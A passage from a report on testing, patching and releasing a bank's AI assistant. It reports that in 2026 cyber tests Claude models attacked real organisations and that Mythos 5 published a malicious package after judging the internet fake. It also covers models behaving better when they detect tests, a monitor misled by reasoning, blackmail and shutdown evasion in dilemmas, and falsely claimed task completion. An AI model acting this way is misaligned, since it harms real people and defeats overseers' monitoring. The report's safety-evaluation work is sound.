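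The gap between the simulation and real use might have arisen because users wrote different things to GPT-5.4 than to its predecessor, or because the simulation ran the model differently from the real service. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The researchers also compared GPT-5.4's behaviour on these openings with its behaviour on openings from its predecessor's conversations, to measure the effect of the change in users' messages.

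Most of the large errors came from the test environment. If it had been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed.

The bank could run part of this check before releasing a new version, by replaying the current assistant on its own conversations and comparing the simulated failure rates with the real ones. A large gap would show that the simulation was faulty. A small gap would be weaker evidence that the simulation was accurate for the new version, which might use the bank's tools in ways the current one doesn't.

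Tools make realistic replays difficult. If the bank replayed "my card has been stolen" with a live connection to the card system, it would block a real customer's card, so the card system has to be simulated. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

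### Old conversations and rare failures

In this study, changes in users' messages caused smaller errors than the environment did, but the models were closely related and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn that the method may not work after a large change in what a model can do. Failure rates also drifted while a single model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI had also changed the models' instructions during that time. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

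Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested much older conversations by replaying about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small for conversations two or three years out of date.

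The average combines errors that were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. Those six relate to tools and longer tasks, and include falsely claiming to have finished a job. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, so they offer few chances for such failures.

Before its first launch, the bank is in a worse position than OpenAI because it has no conversations between customers and an earlier assistant. Its old chats with human staff are more like WildChat. They may give a fair estimate of how often the assistant will quote a wrong fee, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often it will say a card is blocked when it isn't, because that depends on how the assistant uses the card system.

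Replays also reveal little about very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method, as used in this study, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disclosure in one of every 200,000 conversations would still happen 50 times a month at the bank.

### Evidence that replays find new failures

The method's third step, the audit, is meant to catch failures that nobody has listed. The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. When they later audited a simulated release of that model, they found the hacking.

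One success in one attempt is very weak evidence. By the calculation used earlier for planted flaws, it is compatible with an audit that finds only 5% of new failures. Calculator hacking was also an easy target, because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found none. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the audit, and would appear fewer than ten times in only about one of every 200 such audits. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, which gives an overall error of 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit always detects a kind of failure that appears ten times or more. If the audit can't detect some kind of failure,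 it will miss it in both real and simulated conversations, and the prediction will appear to have come true.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also differ from real use because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to notice that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, and had other copies search the tested model's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test and for any thoughts about how it was being overseen.

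| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Remarks about a safety test | Thoughts about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The model identified most tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution". It wrongly labelled some real conversations as tests, mostly when users were trying out its abilities or asking for homework help. Replayed conversations look real to the model because everything before its own reply comes from a real conversation.

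Counting a model's remarks about being tested can badly understate its awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and mentioned them in 11% of interactions. A developer who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

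To decide whether to release the model, the bank needs to know how much this awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, reports a quick experiment on a task that tends to elicit cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from a single task, but a bank that tested with such a line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on that task almost fivefold.

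OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for models that often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose substantially worsened them.

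The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Together they mean the bank can't correct its test results by assuming that models always behave better when tested.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the November report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity during automated audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the model's failure rates in the audits are too low or too high.

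### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

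In the tests, a model had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and neither company knew.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It found the real company online, identified it as real, and attacked it anyway, treating it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the task.

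Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. In under an hour, 15 real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, its reasoning had included the point that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

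In July Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, since the models had believed what they were told. It withdrew that explanation in September, after a closer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Anthropic had edited the evidence in the transcript and rerun Mythos 5 from various points. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the attack, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs one at a time without the history, were much more likely to judge that they came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

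Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company says it had never tried a security exercise that had no solution within its intended limits and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5.

Those percentages aren't failure rates for real use, because the program that runs the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such situations arise outside tests. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated at least part of the situation as fake, and this time it was right, so the new test can't measure how often the model would mistake a real system for a fake one.

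The incidents also exposed a weakness in automatic monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The people involved had set out to measure the models and had not checked the assumption that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet before the first run would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. But knowing about a connection isn't enough to keep a model within its limits. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5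 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The institute's researchers later recreated that test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

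If the bank's assistant reads out a balance in a test after concluding that the customer must be made up, the testers should therefore record a serious failure. They should also check that their copy of the card system is separate from the live one. Before the first test, they could have the assistant block an employee's card and see whether the card still works in a shop.

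## Simple formulations compared with ad hoc patches

When a test turns up a failure, the bank has to decide how to remove it. Out-of-date fees accounted for 25 of the 60 minor failures in its test conversations. Suppose ten of those concerned the overdraft fee, which rose in January. The bank could add a line with the new fee to the assistant's instructions. This would be an ad hoc patch, a change that removes an observed failure without addressing its cause. It would take five minutes and remove ten failures, but the other 15 would remain, and the new line would go out of date at the next increase. The bank could instead repair the problem by making the assistant look up every fee in the current price list, which might take a week but would remove the cause of all 25 failures.

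Both engineers and AI-safety writers advise against relying on patches. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, 43 rules based on practice at Google, Zinkevich recommends starting with a simple model and a simple objective because added complexity slows later releases. Sculley and colleagues, also at Google, warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that shortcuts make a system expensive to maintain. The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that patching a capable system often moves a failure elsewhere. "Simple" can describe the model, its training objective, or the design of the whole system, and the evidence for simplicity differs in each case.

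### Simple models

The best-known argument for simple models comes from a 1990s medical project. Researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project. The most accurate model was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted risk factors.

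Another model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. Accuracy tests could not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test records had also received that treatment.

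The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. Its weights contained no single rule about asthma that the researchers could delete. If they had removed asthma from the records and retrained the network, it might have inferred the condition from related entries, such as wheezing. Even a successful correction would have fixed only the asthma pattern, which the researchers knew about because they could read a different model. Any other condition that gets patients treated sooner could have left a similar pattern. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, although it was less accurate.

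Readable models aren't always much less accurate. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor, plus some terms for pairs of factors. It predicted deaths about as well as the best opaque models they compared it with, and doctors could inspect and correct each curve.

That result came from a table of a few dozen measurements per patient. No readable model can hold a conversation about a stolen card, so the bank has to use a large language model. But it can still leave some decisions, such as whether a customer has passed the identity check, to an ordinary program that an auditor can read line by line. Zinkevich also accepts that complexity is worthwhile once simple improvements run out, and suggests then looking for new sources of information or using deep learning.

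### Simple objectives

Zinkevich advises teams to train a first model on something they can observe and attribute to the system, such as whether a user clicked on a link. Whether the user is happy matters more, but it is very hard to measure, and team members often disagree about the true objective. The choice of measure matters little early in a project because most measures improve together, but later they start to conflict. In one example, an engineer improves a model's predictions of which apps people will install, and installations rise. The team decides not to launch the change because the number of daily users has fallen by 5%.

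A simple objective can leave out something important. The thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy were simple and observable, but they also rewarded flattery.

A patch can't make up for an objective that rewards the wrong thing. Zinkevich describes an app store in which a search for "free games" returns a joke app. If the model is trained to maximise installations and people install the joke app, adding a feature that marks which apps are jokes won't lower its ranking. To fix the problem, an engineer has to change the objective or filter the results afterwards.

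### Simple designs

Technical debt is the future work that a shortcut creates. Sculley and colleagues found that machine-learning systems accumulate it easily because their parts depend on one another in ways the code doesn't show, a problem they summarised as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

One of their examples is a correction cascade, in which a second model learns to correct the first. Suppose the assistant quotes the overdraft fee $5 too low, and the bank trains a small model to adjust its answers upwards. Months later, another team fixes the assistant's instructions. The small model still adds $5, so customers now hear a fee that is $5 too high. Improving one part has made the whole system worse, and the team may conclude that its fix was a mistake.

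A long list of hand-written rules also creates technical debt. Zinkevich considers a complex set of rules unmaintainable and recommends replacing it with a learned model, so the simpler design is sometimes the one that uses more machine learning. Adding a part can also make a system simpler to reason about. The separate program that checks account numbers before the assistant displays them lets the bank's engineers justify the claim that the rate of disclosures is low without understanding the language model.

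Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, list a "reluctance to simplify" among the habits of organisations with very good safety records, such as aircraft carriers. They mean a reluctance to accept simple explanations of events, so their advice doesn't conflict with keeping equipment simple. A bank could follow both pieces of advice by keeping the assistant's design simple and refusing to attribute every odd conversation to "customer error".

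### Fixing failures one at a time

Even a patch that works perfectly removes only one failure, so its value depends on how many others there are. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless cars for about 30 years, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make the cars safe enough if real roads produce a great many different rare dangers.

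The table compares two imaginary cars that meet a dangerous situation equally often. Each danger stops being a problem once engineers have fixed it.

| | Car with a few common hazards | Car with many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each | 1 per million miles | 1 per 10 billion miles |
| Total rate | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Share of the total removed by fixing ten hazards | 100% | 0.01% |
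| Different hazards seen in 10 million miles | 10 | About 100 |
| Share removed by fixing all of those | 100% | 0.1% |

The second car improves very slowly. If engineers fixed every hazard the first time it appeared, they would need about 7 billion miles of driving to halve the total rate. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would remove less than 3% of it.

Engineers can tell which situation they are in by counting repeats. After 10 million miles, each of the first car's hazards has appeared about ten times. The second car has encountered only about 100 of its 100,000 hazards, nearly all just once. The Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of hazards seen exactly once, would correctly show that unseen hazards account for almost none of the first car's risk and nearly all of the second's.

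The bank's minor failures are more like the first car's. Five kinds account for 48 of the 60, so fixing them would prevent about 160,000 of the 200,000 minor failures expected each month. About half of the remaining 40,000 would be of kinds the tests never produced. The bank has no such count for its serious failures, so it can't assume that fixing the first few will make much difference.

*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a more recent essay by Koopman, adds that many edge cases combine ordinary things. A person with a hand on a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting against a fixed pole or a construction worker about to turn the sign round, and the car should respond differently to each. The number of such combinations is practically unlimited. Companies have dealt with this by designing the service so that remote staff help when a car is unsure. This arrangement covers hazards nobody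 has listed, but only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### Patch resistance

Some failures come back after a patch because the patch didn't remove their cause. Yudkowsky calls such problems "patch-resistant". The Arbital article *Patch resistance* gives the example of an AI that can achieve more of its goals if nobody switches it off. Its programmers give it a shutdown function, and it deletes the function. They penalise deletion, so it arranges to restart after shutting down. They penalise that too, and it builds a second system to carry on its work.

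The general pattern is called the "nearest unblocked strategy". When developers penalise the action a system scores highest, the system often switches to a very similar action that falls just outside the definition of what they penalised.

Suppose the bank trains its assistant to get high customer ratings, and the card system is slow. The assistant can give three replies to a customer who wants a card blocked. The bank's first attempted fix takes three points off any reply containing the word "blocked". The second gives a score of zero to any reply that the bank's records contradict.

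| Reply | Average rating | With the word penalty | With false replies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your card is now blocked" (false) | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| "You're all set, nobody can use it" (false) | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| "I've sent the request and will confirm it" (true) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The word penalty changes which false reply scores highest. Only the second change makes the true reply score highest, because it alters what the bank rewards.

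Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for the problem. The system must be searching for actions that score well. The possible actions must be too varied for anyone to list, unlike those in noughts and crosses. And the developers must be unable to state exactly what they want, whereas in chess the rules define a win. An out-of-date fee doesn't meet the first condition, because nothing is pushing the assistant towards the old number. Patching the fee is inefficient, but the assistant won't get round the patch by giving a new false one.

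Critics doubt that competent developers would work as these examples describe. Below the article, a commenter named Paul agrees that maximising a simple goal minus a list of exceptions looks doomed, and therefore doesn't expect anyone to build such a system. The reply is that advanced systems will probably maximise something at some stage, whatever their builders intended. A commenter on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objects that people who patch today's chatbots know them well enough to write fairly general patches. Researchers can measure how general real fixes are.

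### Fixes that failed or caused new failures

The longest record of failed fixes comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Researchers have published many defences, and others have repeatedly broken them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven worked mainly by hiding information that existing attacks relied on, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) still described defences as struggling to keep pace with attacks. It also observed that a machine-learning system, unlike ordinary software, can't be made error-free with short code patches.

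*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a fix works and what else it damages. The team collected 400 cases in which one of eight language models gave genuinely harmful help. For each case they wrote 19 variants of the harmful request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, along with ten harmless requests that shared its structure or alarming words. A good fix makes the model refuse all the harmful versions while still answering the harmless ones. They tested four methods that alter a model's internal activity as it answers.

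Some fixes that blocked the harmful variants well also made the models refuse many harmless neighbours. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, sometimes barely changed when this happened, so a developer who checked only MMLU and the original failure would have thought the fix had almost no side effects. If 500,000 of the bank's monthly conversations contained innocent questions about balances, a fix that made the assistant refuse another 20% of them would add 100,000 needless refusals a month.

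Other fixes correct one error but introduce another nearby. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes a model that wrote "script" instead of "job" in a computer command. Two repair methods corrected the word, but the model then also wrote "job" earlier in the command, where it was wrong. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) found a similar problem in software fixes written by language models. One fix let a program save tables with extra header rows but did not update the code that reads them back in. The test that had been failing now passed, but the program could no longer reliably load its own files.

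Retraining may also fail to remove the original fault. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from camera images to steering. This makes sophisticated behaviour easier to produce but may make bad behaviour hard to correct, because engineers can't tell which training data would change it.

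Some targeted fixes do little damage. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) tested a method for correcting single errors in models that write code. On unrelated problems, a text-matching score fell by 0.14% and 2.03% on two large models and by 4.11% on a small one. The method fits each correction to several wordings of the problem. Its average lead over the best rival was 22.0 points on a new wording, compared with 17.4 on the original, so its advantage did not come only from memorising the test.

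These checks cover only the side effects that someone thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a broader search, which compares an altered model's answers with the original's and describes the differences in words. Its findings included more false statements, contradictions within an answer and blanks for the user to fill in. The bank could run the same kind of comparison on its old test questions after each change.

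### Telling a repair from a patch

The amount of work a change takes is a poor guide to whether it is a repair or a patch. A repair, such as having the assistant look up a fee in the live price list instead of using a stored one, could take one line of code, while a patch could involve retraining a model on millions of words.

The bank can test the diagnosis behind a repair before it changes anything. If outdated instructions caused the wrong fees, the assistant should be wrong about the fees that have changed since the instructions were written and right about the others. If it also gets unchanged fees wrong, there is another cause, which the price list alone won't fix.

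The change should remove the failure even in cases that nobody used to design it. The bank could change an invented fee in a test copy of the price list and see whether the assistant quotes the new number. An assistant given only the extra line about overdrafts would fail this test. Related behaviour should stay the same, so the assistant should still be able to explain what an overdraft is.

Zinkevich gives related advice about using errors to improve a model. If a system ranks long posts too low, engineers should give it information about length and let it learn how to use it, rather than write a rule for posts above a certain length. The change should address the pattern behind the errors, not just the examples that revealed it.

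### Principles compared with rule lists

Anthropic compared a narrow fix with a broader one after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour mainly to gaps in what the safety training covered, rather than to training that accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools the model had in the dilemmas. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

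The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like those in the tests, with replies in which the assistant did nothing wrong. They then tried replies that also discussed the ethical reasons for acting well. Finally, they tried a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model behaved badly in the tests after each kind of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

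| Added training | Amount | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, good actions with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations matched the best result with 1/28 of the data, even though those conversations looked much less like the test. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The result depended on the reasons being good. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%.

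Training a model on situations like the test can also make the test a less reliable warning sign, because the model may do well on it while much of the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost stopped blackmailing people in the test, but in very different situations it still behaved badly far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

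*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether principles work better than a longer list of rules. The researchers wrote three versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. All three contained the same five rules. The first had only these rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added many detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The researchers trained models on texts about each version and then on examples of good behaviour.

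Both longer versions of the rules, one with subrules and one with reasons, reduced bad behaviour in the tests. Reasons did more than subrules to reduce one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In another, it fell from 6% to 2% and 0%, respectively. The experiment therefore supports explaining rules, but also shows that adding more rules can help.

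Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that this kind of training is easy to undo. They taught a model a charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as strongly as before.

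The model also had trouble following charter rules that appeared in the texts but not in the later examples. Learning about the charter raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The training also had much less effect on the model's choices when the researchers replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, whereas Kutasov and colleagues had found that their training's benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of the leading companies.

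These results suggest that the bank should explain why the assistant must check a customer's identity and also demonstrate the check in many kinds of conversation. The bank should search its training examples for exceptions, because a few examples of clerks waiving the check for familiar customers could undo the training. The bank would not detect this problem by asking the assistant whether identity checks matter.

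### OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its own rules on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update also retires much of the detailed guidance on style and explains existing principles more clearly.

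Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He writes that the five values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character. He also objects that OpenAI treated some sections as style and removed them, including those telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. If he is right, simplifying the document removed some of its substance.

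The new version still contains very specific rules. One requires the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when a task appears to be a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. The rule would apply to incidents like the attacks on real systems in the summer of 2026. Mowshowitz asks why it mentions only side effects, since an action's direct effects can be just as real. A model that followed the wording literally could miss the point of the rule, the weakness that explained principles are supposed to fix.

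We can't yet tell from the change whether principles work better in practice. OpenAI says its current models do not fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The measured evidence still comes from experiments like those of Kutasov, Li and Baines.

### When a patch is the right choice

Some flaws need a patch before anyone has diagnosed them. When GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear, OpenAI changed the model's instructions the same night. If the bank's assistant disclosed an account, the bank should switch off the assistant's access to balances within minutes, even if this also blocks many harmless answers.

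Patches also suit narrow problems and problems that keep changing. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow weakness, such as one particular jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). Zinkevich calls spam filtering "a war" in which engineers have to keep adding rules and updating models because spammers adapt to each defence. Fraudsters will adapt to the bank's defences too, so the bank will need people to write new patches for as long as the assistant runs.

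An urgent patch becomes technical debt if nobody removes it. The bank could add the line about the overdraft fee tonight and finish the price-list lookup next week. It should then delete the line and retest the assistant. Otherwise the assistant will have two sources for the fee, and they will give different amounts after the next increase.

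## What frequent testing adds and what it costs

In one month, the bank might connect the assistant to the live price list, rewrite its greeting and accept a new model from its vendor. If it tested only at the end and found the assistant disclosing balances, any of the three changes could be the cause. If it tested after each change, it would suspect the latest one first. It would still have to test the final combination, because changes can interact, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

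Regular tests also reveal drift, a gradual change in the system or its use that the bank did not plan. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers of hosted language models change them without announcing a new version. A bank that runs the same questions every Monday can date such a change to within a week.

Companies that train their own models can also save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and test each one. If a failure is absent from one checkpoint and common in the next, the cause probably lies in the training between them. Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, as a Viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM points out, so each retrained model needs thorough tests, which take time. A team therefore needs to retrain often enough to keep its model current while leaving enough time to test each version properly.

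### Regression tests

A regression is the loss of something that used to work. To catch regressions, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important tasks and past failures, and running it whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change. The bank's set would include questions about the overdraft fee and requests to block a card while the card system is slow.

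A new version of a model can score better on average and still fail tasks the old version solved. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of small open models. In five updates, the old versions solved between 121 and 296 of the usable tasks in a programming test, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict which answers an update breaks. No sign worked best for every task and update, so the bank can't safely limit its retests to answers that look doubtful.

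Small updates tend to break less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong 2.3% of the judgements that 3.7 Flash had got right, while some major overhauls caused severe losses. Even a 2.3% loss would matter to the bank. Its assistant handled 2,940 of the 3,000 test conversations without a minor failure, so the same loss would add about 68 failures. If the update also repaired all 60 old failures, the overall failure rate would barely change, but customers would have entirely different problems.

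Some of these reversals would come from the model's randomness. The bank can run the old version twice to learn how many reversals to expect without any update.

Other recent studies found regressions by testing at each update. *Alteron* (2026) tested a text classifier across three successive updates and flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi and Da Silva, 2025) found that further training on data from other programming languages raised a code model's syntax errors by up to 12%. *Test Before You Deploy* reports regressions that did not show up in overall scores. This is good evidence for testing every update, but none of these studies compared teams that test often with teams that test rarely. No one has yet measured how much earlier frequent testing catches a failure.

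### Increasing exposure in stages

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a release in four steps.

1. Developers run the new version on a fixed set of inputs.
2. They send it copies of live requests and record its replies without showing them to users. This is called shadow traffic.
3. They let it serve a small share of users, in what engineers call a canary release.
4. They release it to everyone.

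Shadow traffic has a drawback for the bank. The customer responds to the old version's reply, so after the first message the new version is given a conversation that contains the old version's replies instead of its own.

A canary release can be run as a randomized experiment. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, explain how Netflix randomly assigns some users to the new software and others to a copy of the old. Both groups use the service at the same time, so a busy weekend affects them equally. Netflix compares the whole range of results, because the average delay before a film starts can stay the same while very long delays become more common. Even a fair comparison in August may not predict how the software will perform in December. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a model is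 updated in response to drift, use is still changing while the canary runs, and the drift may have corrupted the new version's training data.

The bank can use the rule of three to judge how quickly to expand. If n conversations pass without a serious failure, the rule bounds the rate of such failures at 3/n, so the bank should expect at most about n × 3/n = 3 in the next n conversations. If the next stage has ten times as many conversations, the limit is about 30. The table starts from 3,000 conversations without a serious failure and assumes that the later stages have none either.

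| Size of each new stage | Stages before a full month of 10 million | Most failures to expect in a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to everything before it | 12 | 3 |
| Ten times everything before it | 3 | 30 |

These limits are averages. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, an equal-sized stage would contain seven or more failures about 3 times in 100. The limits also assume that the first customers resemble the later ones, so the bank should choose the first customers at random instead of inviting volunteers.

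The slower plan need not take long, since 3,000 conversations is about 13 minutes of full traffic. Grading them takes longer, and a conversation counts as clean only once someone has checked it. If the bank expands before then, it does so without knowing whether those conversations were clean.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) require 95% confidence that the next stage will contain no failures, which is stricter than limiting the expected number. They calculate how confident someone must be beforehand that the system has no fault that could cause a failure. If the next stage equals all past use, 82% is enough. If it is ten times larger, 93% is needed, so nearly all of the final confidence must exist before the release begins. Few engineers would claim 82% for a language model, though they might for the small program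 that checks account numbers.

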